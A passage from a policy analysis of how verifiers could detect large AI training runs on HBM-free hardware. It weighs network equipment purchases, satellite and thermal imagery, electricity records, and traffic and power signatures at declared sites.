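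In the wafer-scale cluster, each wafer receives about 4 TB of parameters from the memory servers during each 10-second update, according to the earlier estimate. This takes four 800-gigabit links per wafer, arranged in the table as four parallel networks. With four times as many tokens per update, one link per wafer would be enough, and the cluster would need only about 7,600 transceivers. The wafer-scale row leaves out the memory servers' own links. The table also omits the Groq 3, whose chips forward data for each other and so depend less on separate switches.

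Real networks can use fewer modules than these totals. Some 800-gigabit modules carry two 400-gigabit links, which would reduce the H100 cluster's count from 144,000 to about 84,000. Many operators also install fewer upward links than a full network needs. Google seems to use far fewer modules per chip than the table suggests. I-Connect007 reports TrendForce's projection that nearly 4 million Google chips shipped in 2026 will need over 6 million modules, or about 1.5 each. Google connects its chips differently, but at that rate 64,000 cards would need only 96,000 modules.

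Newer switches reduce the count too. A 102.4-terabit chip such as Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 can offer 256 ports at 400 gigabits, so two tiers would be enough for all 24,000 H100s. The network would then need 72,000 ports, or about 280 switch chips instead of 940. A verifier who relied on a fixed number of switches per accelerator would have to revise that number with each new generation of switches.

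### Does avoiding HBM mean more networking?

A cluster without HBM might need more networking, because chips with less memory have to split the model more finely. In an example from Xu and colleagues that compares two chips with HBM, holding the training state (the parameters, gradients and optimizer records) of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes at least 102 H100s with 80 GB each, or 236 Google chips with about 34 GB each. By the formula above, dividing each layer among 16 chips instead of eight would roughly double the traffic each chip sends per operation.

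Training on small SRAM chips would require frequent communication between chips, as expected. A trillion-parameter model would have to be spread over at least 32,000 Groq 3 chips, so nearly every step of the calculation would involve traffic between them.

GDDR cards have enough memory to avoid a finer split, but they lack the H100's fast links to neighboring cards. At 30% utilization, eight cards sharing each layer would each send about 15 GB per second. PCI Express carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, so these transfers would take up nearly a quarter of each card's time, compared with less than a tenth for the H100s. The developer could accept the delay or buy more network links. Buying more links would help a verifier, but using GDDR doesn't require it.

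Wafer-scale systems don't fit the expectation because each wafer does the work of many ordinary chips, and traffic that would cross cables in an H100 cluster stays on the silicon. Even with four links per system, the wafer-scale cluster in the table needs about a fifth as many transceivers as the H100s.

Heavy network purchases would therefore be a reasonable sign of small SRAM chips or densely connected graphics cards, but a poor sign of wafer-scale systems. A verifier shouldn't treat such purchases as a general sign of HBM-free training.

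### One order among 80 million modules

The market for fast optics has grown sharply. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) reports that over 42 million modules of 400 gigabits or faster shipped in 2025, split between 400- and 800-gigabit types. Almost 20 million more shipped in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). The company expects shipments of 800-gigabit modules to more than double in 2026, which would mean over 40 million, and shipments of 1.6-terabit modules to exceed 10 million.

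A second forecast is fairly close. TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) projects over 92 million transceivers of all kinds in 2026, compared with 26.5 million in 2023. It also expects modules of 800 gigabits or faster to make up over 60% of the total, or about 55 million.

At the first quarter's pace, the industry ships about 80 million modules of 400 gigabits or faster a year. The densest GDDR network would use 384,000, which is 0.5% of a year's shipments or 42 hours of production. The sparser one would use 0.04%, about the same as that cluster's share of leading-edge logic wafers. By the rule used earlier for wafers, reliably detecting even the larger order would require measuring the year's shipments and declared uses to within about 0.15%, and market estimates are much less precise than that.

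Public figures on switch chips are harder to find. If about three quarters of the 55 million fastest modules plug into switches, they would occupy the ports of roughly 600,000 chips of the 51.2-terabit class. The GDDR cluster's 190 to 2,500 chips would be 0.03% to 0.4% of these. The best-known designers, Broadcom and Nvidia, are both American. As a hint of the scale, sample output in *FinanceHarness* (2026), a paper on an automated financial research tool, puts Nvidia's networking revenue at $14.8 billion in one quarter, triple the level a year earlier. That output is machine-written, so a verifier would want to check the figure against Nvidia's accounts.

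Demand for fast optical transceivers comes mostly from AI. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) values AI-focused transceivers at $16.5 billion in 2025 and $26 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is about 87% of the $19 billion that Cignal AI reports for all data-center optics, although the two firms may define the market differently. In AI's share of demand, fast transceivers are therefore more like HBM than like logic wafers, of which AI chips use only about an eighth.

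A dense network is good evidence that a building contains an AI cluster, but it can't show whether the cluster trains models or only runs finished ones. Xu and colleagues explain that fast, predictable links matter especially when a large model answers users in real time.

### Which suppliers would notice?

Suppliers know their own customers, and the order would be a much larger share of one supplier's sales than of the whole market. Dividing Cignal AI's first-quarter revenue by its module count gives at most about $385 per module, so 384,000 modules would cost up to $150 million. The largest maker, Innolight of China, sold more than $5 billion of data-center optics in 2025. An unfamiliar customer who accounted for 3% of its sales would be hard to miss. An order for the sparser network would cost about $12 million and attract less attention.

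Current shortages make purchases harder to trace in one way and easier in another. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* reports that cloud builders have gone from two or three optics suppliers to between five and seven, so a verifier would have to combine records from more companies to find one customer's total. But Bu's *高盛大幅上修27/28年光模块需求，称供应链紧张将是明年最大出货瓶颈* reports that managers interviewed by Goldman Sachs said every module they shipped was going into a data center instead of a distributor's stock. Inspectors can match shipments to installed equipment more easily when few modules sit in warehouses, though stocks could grow once supply improves.

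Most records of transceiver purchases would be in China. Chinese companies account for nearly two thirds of supply and hold seven of the top ten places among suppliers, according to *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026). Innolight and Eoptolink lead in revenue, followed by the American company Coherent. In August 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models, but the final rule did not cover them, according to *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외* (권, 2026).

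This division is useful for an agreement between the United States and China, but more for tracking American purchases than Chinese ones. Chinese exporters would know a good deal about what American buyers order. The builders of a cluster in China could buy modules domestically without creating a customs record, and the Goldman Sachs interviews suggest that Chinese demand will exceed 50 million modules.

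American companies hold one part of the Chinese supply chain, the signal-processing chip that cleans up the data in most fast modules. *直击光博会* (Li, 2026) quotes an exhibitor at a Shenzhen trade fair who said foreign companies such as Broadcom and Marvell have deep experience in these chips, while some Chinese companies still need to improve. Records of chip sales could help inspectors check the output that module makers report, but they couldn't show which data center received a particular module.

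The most useful check would be to compare a customer's network purchases with its declared computers. A company that bought 300,000 fast transceivers but declared no AI cluster would have to explain where they were. Nvidia could do part of this comparison, since it sells graphics cards, network cards and switches. Inspectors could also read the serial number that most transceivers store in memory, but operators replace and resell transceivers so often that a full registry would be laborious to maintain.

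Transceiver records may soon start to cover less of the network as manufacturers adopt co-packaged optics. This design puts the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, so the switch needs no separate transceivers. Bu cites Goldman Sachs's forecast of 10,000 such switches in 2026, 92,000 in 2027 and 131,000 in 2028. A verifier would need records from the smaller number of companies that make the switches. Those switches contain advanced logic dies, so the foundry register described earlier could include them. The two sets of records would then be less independent, because a dishonest foundry could falsify both.

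### Has anyone proposed an inventory?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for an inventory of networking equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposed AI agreements into 34 categories, and none is an inventory of switches or transceivers. Five of the eight proposals would limit the bandwidth or delay of chips' connections. The categories are broad, so a proposal could mention network equipment even though no category names it. For example, the category for export controls on chips not made for AI might include switch chips.

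Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests monitoring purchases of equipment used to build and operate data centers as one way to find undeclared ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes searching customs data for unusual movements of key components. Neither names switches or transceivers as the goods to watch. Baker and colleagues would attach monitoring devices to network cards and switches, but the devices would examine traffic at known sites and wouldn't help find unknown ones.

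Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for monitoring purchases. Baker describes how the 2015 nuclear agreement required Iran to notify the UN Security Council, and get its approval, before importing a wide range of nuclear-related goods. An AI agreement could require similar notice for large orders of fast switches and transceivers. This requirement would need to cover domestic sales too, and it would involve many more transactions, nearly all of them for lawful data centers.

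The data for a first attempt at detection already exist, but most are privately held. Epoch AI says its public estimates of chip components leave out networking equipment. SemiAnalysis sells a model of spending on switches, transceivers and copper cables for AI clusters that includes each vendor's share. A verifier could use such a model to learn what normal purchases look like, then ask suppliers for the customer records that market research can't provide.

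### Training with less communication

Low-communication training needs much less traffic between groups of chips. Each group makes many updates to its own copy of the model before combining its changes with the other groups' changes, whereas in ordinary training all the copies combine their gradients at every update. If the groups exchange data once every 100 updates, the average traffic between them falls by a factor of about 100.

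Researchers have achieved reductions of that size in experiments. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard, Donchev and colleagues at Google reported training models with billions of parameters to similar quality with about one hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The reference run's model would be hundreds of times larger, and the result may not hold at that scale. But later work may have achieved similar reductions with larger models, so a verifier shouldn't assume that the method fails for them.

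The reduction applies only between groups. Each group still has to hold the whole model, and its chips still exchange partial results in every layer, so the fast links within a server or rack remain necessary. The upper part of the scale-out network, where most of the switch ports and long fiber links are, becomes less important. A cluster that would have needed three tiers might need only two in each group, reducing the ports per endpoint from five to three. If each group fitted on a single switch, one port per endpoint would be enough.

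This makes network purchases a less dependable signal. A large order would still be informative, but a small one would be weak evidence that no cluster exists, particularly for wafer-scale systems, which need few links anyway. Purchases would also reveal less about a cluster divided among distant sites. Ordinary training across such sites needs many long-distance optical modules, which are sold in a smaller and more specialized market. Cignal AI reports that the first large deployments of the newest type, at Meta, began only in early 2026. With low-communication training, the sites could exchange updates over far more ordinary connections.

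## Could satellites and electricity records find the building?

If the reference run took place at one site, a verifier could probably find it using satellite images and electricity records. The site would draw about 35 to 130 megawatts (MW), depending on the chips, and the best-known public test of satellite detection found every data center above 10 MW. A site for a run a tenth of the size would draw somewhere near 10 MW or less, and there is very little evidence on whether a verifier could find a site that small. Even at full size, an image or a meter reading could show that a site is probably a data center, but not which chips are inside. Figures below without a named source are illustrative estimates.

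### From chip power to facility power

A processor does no mechanical work, so almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat. That heat has to leave the building, or the chips would soon have to shut down. This is true with or without HBM, so avoiding HBM does not weaken this layer of detection. It may strengthen it, because the HBM-free designs compared earlier all use more electricity than H100s for the same training.

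Epoch AI, which keeps a catalog of large AI data centers, calculates a facility's power from its chip power in two steps:

IT power = chip power × 1.74

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power covers all the computing equipment, including ordinary processors, memory and network switches. The factor of 1.74 comes from a recent Nvidia server design, and Epoch AI uses it for servers whose exact overhead it can't look up. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) accounts for cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most other owners.

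The 64,000 GDDR cards in the reference run draw 38 MW, all the IT equipment together draws 67 MW, and the whole facility draws 80 to 94 MW. The same overhead factors give about 1,460 to 1,700 watts per chip for H100s, which is consistent with the earlier figure of 1,500 for Colossus.

| Hardware | Chip power | IT power | Facility power | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, with HBM | 17 MW | 29 MW | 35–41 MW | 6,000–29,000 m² |
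| RTX PRO 6000, GDDR | 38 MW | 67 MW | 80–94 MW | 13,000–67,000 m² |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, GDDR | 22 MW | 38 MW | 46–53 MW | 8,000–38,000 m² |
| LPDDR stand-in | 54 MW | 93 MW | 112–130 MW | 19,000–93,000 m² |
| WSE-3, wafer-scale SRAM | 44 MW | 50 MW | 60–70 MW | 10,000–50,000 m² |
| Groq 3, small SRAM chip | 32 MW | 56 MW | 68–79 MW | 11,000–56,000 m² |

The WSE-3 figure already covers a complete system, so its row uses only Epoch AI's smaller factor of 1.14 for equipment outside the servers. The floor areas are rough. The low end assumes 5 kW/m², based on an estimate quoted by Koopmanschap and Barten that a 10 MW cluster fits in about 2,000 m². The high end assumes 1 kW/m², the density of a 100 MW data center in the United Arab Emirates that covers 100,000 m².

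### What a large site looks like from above

Removing 80 MW of heat takes large outdoor equipment. If the air warms by 10°C, fans have to move about 6,600 cubic meters of it a second. Cooling towers would remove the same heat by evaporating about 2,900 cubic meters of water a day, more than an Olympic swimming pool holds.

Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation where power arrives from the grid. Warehouses can be just as large, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that they have trucks and loading areas around their edges instead. Analysts need images with pixels of 50 centimeters or smaller to identify most of the equipment. The pattern varies by country. Chinese substations, for example, are often inside buildings, with only the cables showing.

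The number and size of a site's cooling fans indicate how much power it uses. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. At about 30 MW per tower, the GDDR cluster would need about three towers, and the H100 cluster would need one or two. If the GDDR site used air-cooled chillers of 1 MW each instead, it would need 80 or more.

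When Epoch AI could compare its power estimates with another value, they were between 77% and 118% of that value. It has also made at least one large error, when it mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

A power estimate is little help in identifying which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site at 199,000 H100-equivalents (by 8-bit speed) on 237 MW of IT power, or about 1,190 watts each. An analyst who applied that ratio to the GDDR cluster would estimate 56,000 H100-equivalents, but the cards' combined rated speed is equivalent to only about 33,000. This overestimate is fairly harmless for a verifier, because it makes the site look more worth inspecting.

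Some large sites have little visible cooling. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power. But the Max-Q card uses only 300 watts, so an HBM-free cluster might suit such a building better than a cluster of the newest HBM chips. A verifier should therefore treat visible cooling as good evidence of a data center but give little weight to its absence.

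### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how a site becomes harder to identify visually as it shrinks. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, the site usually has tall cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers. These are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, and they look out of place beside a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

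An analyst would have nothing distinctive to look for with small clusters. At 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, long boxes also found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, the cluster fits in a 12-meter container cooled by the kind of packaged air conditioner found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

The evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes from a satellite classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

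Four misses are too few to establish a detection rate. A classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range. A perfect score above 10 MW is encouraging, but how strong that evidence is depends on the number of sites. If there were 20, for example, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%.

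False alarms matter just as much when searching a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large industrial buildings, analysts would have 1,000 false leads, perhaps as many as there are real data centers of that size.

The 10 MW limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten write that, with concealment, facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

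### What Epoch AI's catalog shows

Epoch AI has the best public record of finding real sites. It starts with news, company announcements, social media posts and existing databases, then looks for the buildings in satellite images and checks them against permits. Air-quality permits are especially useful because they list the backup generators, whose total capacity is often close to the site's peak demand. A search for one site sometimes turns up others, as when the researchers were looking for a Meta data center in Ohio and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

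Epoch AI's catalog has grown quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that it covered 15% of known AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that, as of December 3, 2026, it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

The 46% figure is not a hidden site's chance of discovery, because the catalog favors large sites, most of them in the United States, and few of their owners were trying to keep them secret. Epoch AI says it may miss obscure sites, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Almost every cluster in the table above is below 100 MW. Even measured against the world total at the end of 2025, the capacity missing from the catalog would be about 360 times the size of the reference cluster.

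The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious, concluding that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction at known sites than for finding new ones, because many data centers look too generic. Its study of the Emirati data center shows how well tracking can work. The company announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. A large data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so a verifier would have many chances to photograph a new one, but far fewer if the cluster were installed in an existing building.

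### Has thermal imaging worked?

Thermal infrared cameras measure the temperature of surfaces, so they could help distinguish a working data center from an empty one or a warehouse. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed sites, but nobody appears to have published a test of how many unknown data centers the method finds or how many false alarms it gives.

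Resolution is the main difficulty. The thermal sensor on the public Landsat 8 satellite has pixels 100 meters across (Friedland and Holloway, 2026, *Satellite Thermal Imaging for Solar Infrastructure Assessment*). A 2,000 m² building fills only a fifth of one pixel, so a roof 10°C warmer than its surroundings would raise the reading by about 2°C. The best commercial satellites, HotSat-1 and its successor HotSat-2 (launched in spring 2026), have 3.5-meter pixels, so the same building would cover about 160 of them.

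Both kinds of sensor have produced images of known data centers. Friedland (2025) used Landsat 8 to show that one data center in Atlanta was warmer than the buildings around it. SatVu (2025), the company behind the HotSat satellites, released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show the cooling systems and substations. But according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the mine uses 700 MW, which is about eight times as much as the GDDR cluster. The image is good evidence that the method works on a very large site whose location is already known.

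A much larger study seemed to find a heat signal at ordinary data centers too. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite temperatures before and after thousands of data centers outside dense cities began operating. Temperatures rose by about 2°C on average, and a rise of 1°C extended up to 4.5 km away. Judge (2026) disputes in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that waste heat was the cause. Most of the sites were small, around 10 to 20 MW, and Judge argues that concrete roofs and car parks alone could explain the warming.

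A rough calculation supports Judge. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers 64 square kilometers, and 20 MW spread over that area is 0.3 watts per square meter. Sunlight delivers about 200 watts per square meter on average, so the waste heat is far too weak to warm the whole area by 1°C. Marinoni and colleagues used pixels 500 meters across, and at that scale a new data center may look much like any other new building with a large roof. High-resolution thermal images would probably be most useful for checking a short list of suspicious buildings.

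### What electricity records add

Electricity records provide separate evidence because they don't depend on what the building looks like. A data center's demand is high and steady day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. The GDDR site would use about 250 gigawatt-hours over 120 days. Its demand would match that of roughly 80,000 American homes, based on the comparison in Scher and Thiergart.

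An 80 MW site would not stand out in national electricity totals. US power plants generate around 500 gigawatts on average, so the site would account for less than 0.02% of the supply, while the grid loses about 5% on the way to customers. Records for individual customers are more useful, because a utility has to plan for a new demand of 80 MW and often has to build a substation for it, which leaves a record months before the chips start running. In Memphis, the local utility published the location and capacity of the substations it planned for Colossus.

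The cluster would be hard to pick out because other customers have similar demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide (a 70% interval). That estimate dates from 2023, probably missed many Chinese and company-owned sites, and is likely well below today's number. The United States also had 137 known cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, almost the same as the GDDR cluster. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also draw power steadily.

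Even so, a list of every customer with steady demand above 10 MW would be short enough to work through. If it had 5,000 sites worldwide and each inspection team could visit two a week, 50 teams would finish in about a year. Satellite images would shorten the list by ruling out sites that are easy to recognize from above, such as paper mills. The list soon becomes unmanageable if the threshold drops below 10 MW. There could be as many as 30,000 data centers above 1 MW, not counting hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses with similar demand. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers.

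Cooperation is a bigger obstacle than the length of the list. Foreign inspectors can use satellite images without anyone's permission, but they would need a right to see the electricity records and some way to check them, because a government hiding a cluster could also control the utility that supplied it.

Utility records also miss electricity that a site generates for itself, which is becoming more common at AI data centers. But large generators can be seen from the air, and their pollution can sometimes be measured from space. In April 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, when xAI had been offered permits for only 15. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that a NASA satellite measured pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, which needs nearly a gigawatt. The GDDR site would need less than a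 tenth of that, and the satellite's pixels are 2 by 4.5 km, so the method may not work for a site that small.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat visual detection and power monitoring as independent, but both weaken as a site gets smaller because both depend on how much power the site uses. The two methods could still fail independently in many other ways. For example, a building that looks ordinary could still have a revealing electricity bill.

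### Does the extra power make the cluster easier to find?

For the full reference run, the site would exceed 10 MW with or without HBM. The H100 cluster would draw 35 to 41 MW, and every HBM-free design would draw more. The extra equipment in an HBM-free design should still help an analyst recognize the site. Spreading the run over a year would cut the power by two thirds, to about 29 MW for the GDDR site and about 12 MW for the H100 site.

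The choice of chip matters more for smaller runs. The table shows the facility power needed for a 120-day run of 10^25 FLOP, and the smallest 120-day run that would require 10 MW.

| Hardware | Facility power at 10^25 FLOP | Smallest run that would draw 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| H100, with HBM | 3.5–4.1 MW | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| RTX PRO 6000, GDDR | 8.0–9.4 MW | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, GDDR | 4.6–5.3 MW | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
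| LPDDR stand-in | 11–13 MW | 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| WSE-3, wafer-scale SRAM | 6.0–7.0 MW | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Groq 3, small SRAM chip | 12–13 MW | 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

The LPDDR stand-in would move from below 10 MW to just above it because its chips are slow, and so would the Groq 3 because it needs extra chips for memory at this size. The 600-watt GDDR cards would come close to 10 MW, and the Max-Q cards would draw only slightly more than the H100s. So avoiding HBM can make a run of this size easier to detect, but only slightly if the developer chooses efficient cards.

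Any of these sites could be detected, but none certainly would be. Most would draw between 3.2 and 10 MW, a range in which Clymer's sample had no data centers. The next useful experiment would be to run a classifier on a few dozen known data centers in that range, and on many ordinary buildings to measure false alarms. At 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, the GDDR site would draw less than 1 MW and look much like a supermarket or a small hospital.

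### Is it better to track the chips?

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, but they also want verifiers to monitor data centers. They give three reasons for monitoring them, and each applies differently when the chips have no HBM.

One objection is that a state could probably hide the sites that matter. Dividing the hardware among small sites makes it harder to find through satellites and electricity records, because a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Newer evidence supports this objection for sites of that size, which satellites may well miss. A single large site looks easier to find, since Clymer's classifier found all of the large sites in its sample and Epoch AI's coverage has roughly tripled.

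Their argument will probably get stronger over time, though. They expect chips to do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, while Pilz and colleagues measured a slower rate of 1.34 in leading AI supercomputers. At those rates, the power needed for the GDDR reference run would fall below 10 MW in about five to seven years. Better algorithms could have the same effect sooner. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer could match the reference model on less than 10 MW in about two years, even with today's GDDR cards.

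Their second reason is that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. In 2024, more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI, and some data centers hold government secrets that no state would want inspectors near. This reason is convincing for chips that only AI developers buy, but weaker for graphics cards, because a registry would have to include many ordinary owners whom a search for sites above 10 MW would leave alone.

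The third reason is that the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories able to make AI chips. That still applies to the processors in HBM-free chips, but most of those chips skip the HBM and advanced-packaging stages. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips may have no traceable owner, which roughly limits how large a hidden cluster could be. That limit doesn't apply to HBM-free clusters, because the count leaves out most of their chips.

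Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips is therefore less persuasive for a large cluster without HBM than for one with it. For the full reference run, searching for buildings deserves at least as much effort as a chip registry. For a run a tenth of the size, the registry is probably still better, provided it covers workstation cards.

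## At a known site, can traffic and electrical load show that chips are training?

Traffic and electrical load can probably show that chips are training if inspectors can install their own instruments and choose where to put them. Suppose an owner has declared a building full of HBM-free chips and says they answer users' questions or render films. If the chips were training a large model instead, they would usually send far more data between servers, and their power use would rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Researchers have tested both signals, mostly on chips with HBM. The results should carry over well to graphics cards but less well to small SRAM chips. Calculations below without a named source are illustrative estimates.

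### Why training has a rhythm

Chips that train one model work in synchronized rounds. In each round, they run data through the model (the forward pass), calculate the gradients (the backward pass) and exchange them. No chip can begin the next round until the exchange is over, so the chips alternate between calculating and waiting together. The reference run would repeat this cycle about every 10 seconds, about a million times in total.

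A site that serves users runs many copies of a finished model, and each copy can answer requests without data from the others, so the site has no such shared cycle. Rendering is similar, because separate servers can draw separate frames.

### An experiment with four chips

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a study hosted by MIRI, is the most direct test of the traffic difference. The researchers connected two servers, each with two A100s, by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link and recorded the traffic between them.

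They trained two language models across all four chips, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. For comparison, they ran already-trained models to generate text, images and short videos. They also tried the low-communication training described earlier, treating each server as a separate group.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 to 3 GB per second on average |
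| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Answering text requests | About 10 KB per second on average |
| Generating images | Peaks near 700 KB per second |
| Generating videos | Below 1 MB per second, with long gaps between bursts |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB per second, which inspectors could use as an alarm threshold or as a physical cap on the link. A cap would make ordinary training impractical. The Llama run moved more than 10 TB, which takes about an hour and a half at 2 GB per second but almost four months at 1 MB per second. Low-communication training moved only about 100 GB, which would take 28 hours under the cap, so a cap alone would slow it much less. Its traffic still easily exceeded the alarm threshold.

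The limit would need adjusting for each site. Image generation came close to it with only one request every two seconds, so a busier site could exceed it lawfully. Loading a model onto the chips also briefly exceeds it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending the model through a server that inspectors trust.

They acknowledge substantial limitations. The monitoring software ran on the owner's hardware, so they call this version "trivially spoofable". It took a reading every 15 seconds, too slow to show individual exchanges, and did not cover every network connection a real server has. The models were small, and production systems split models in more complicated ways.

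Whether traffic reveals training also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the better ones, so most of the work is inference. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small set of added parameters, so chips have fewer gradients to exchange. The experiment tested neither method. It provides good evidence that traffic can reveal the first, largest stage of training, but little evidence about later stages.

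### Does this work for chips with little memory?

Traffic during serving was low partly because of where the researchers measured it. Their text model had 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each, and each server had 160 GB of memory. The model therefore fitted in one server, and only requests and answers needed to cross the link they measured.

Serving a model that doesn't fit on one chip also requires constant communication between chips. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) describes how the chips exchange partial results and often can't continue until those results arrive. The table shows how many chips it takes to serve a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, which is far fewer than it takes to train one.

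| Hardware | Memory per chip | Chips to serve the model |
|---|---|---|
| H100, with HBM | 80 GB | 13 |
| RTX PRO 6000, GDDR | 96 GB | 11 |
| LPDDR stand-in | 160 GB | 7 |
| WSE-3, on-wafer memory only | 44 GB | 23 |
| Groq 3, SRAM only | 0.5 GB | 2,000 |

Inside a group of chips that share a model, traffic volume can't separate serving from training. Suppose t chips share every layer and the model uses H numbers to represent each token. Serving needs only the forward pass, which has a third of the arithmetic of training but half of the exchanges between chips. The earlier formula for training then gives:

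bytes per operation in training ≈ 2(t − 1) ÷ 9H

bytes per operation in serving ≈ (t − 1) ÷ 3H

Serving therefore sends about 1.5 times as much data per operation as training. The huge gap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured should reappear only at the edge of a group of chips large enough to hold the whole model. This is an inference that nobody appears to have tested on HBM-free hardware.

An example shows how much the meter's position matters. Nvidia puts 256 Groq 3 chips in a rack, with a total of 128 GB of SRAM, so eight racks have barely enough memory to hold the model. Suppose each rack holds an eighth of the layers and the group processes 100,000 tokens per second. With H at 16,000, each token's intermediate result is 32 KB, and every rack has to send it to the next.

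| Where the meter is | Serving | Reference training run |
|---|---|---|
| Between two racks in the group | 3.2 GB per second | About 51 GB per second each way |
| At the edge of the eight-rack group | 0.2 MB per second | About 51 GB per second each way |

The training figure assumes that the run processes 1.6 million tokens per second and that its single copy of the model is spread across 32,000 chips, or 125 racks. A meter around one rack would record as much traffic from lawful serving as the A100s produced in training, so lawful serving would constantly trigger the 1 MB alarm. At the edge of the group, serving traffic would stay well below the limit, while training traffic would be about 50,000 times the limit.

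For GDDR cards, the right boundary is only two eight-card servers. That is close to the experiment's setup, so the result should apply fairly directly.

Larger groups also allow more training inside the boundary. At 30% utilization, eight Groq racks could perform almost 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 120 days without sending gradients across the boundary, which exceeds the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. Two servers of GDDR cards could perform only about 2.5 × 10^22. The eight racks could hold the training state of a model with at most about 64 billion parameters, but a verifier who cared about runs of that size would also need evidence from inside the group.

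Some lawful serving sends a lot of data across the edge. Many operators use one set of chips to read the prompt and another to write the answer, and send the model's stored data about the prompt, called the KV cache, from the first set to the second. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) describes doing this between data centers, which needs just under 100 gigabits per second for long prompts. That could be 12,000 times the proposed limit.

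The direction of traffic could help show that chips are training. A KV cache or a model being loaded travels mainly one way, while copies of a model in training both send and receive gradients. Direction would be especially useful for wafer-scale systems that keep their parameters in external memory. Parameters may flow into the wafers during both serving and training, but in the reference run each wafer would also send back about 200 GB of gradients per second.

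### How large are the power swings?

The cycle of calculating and waiting also appears in the electricity supply. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements from a large training job on H100s. The measurements show that a chip draws close to its maximum power while calculating and can fall close to idle while exchanging gradients. Most of the variation repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. Because thousands of chips do this together, the swings can reach tens of megawatts at one data center.

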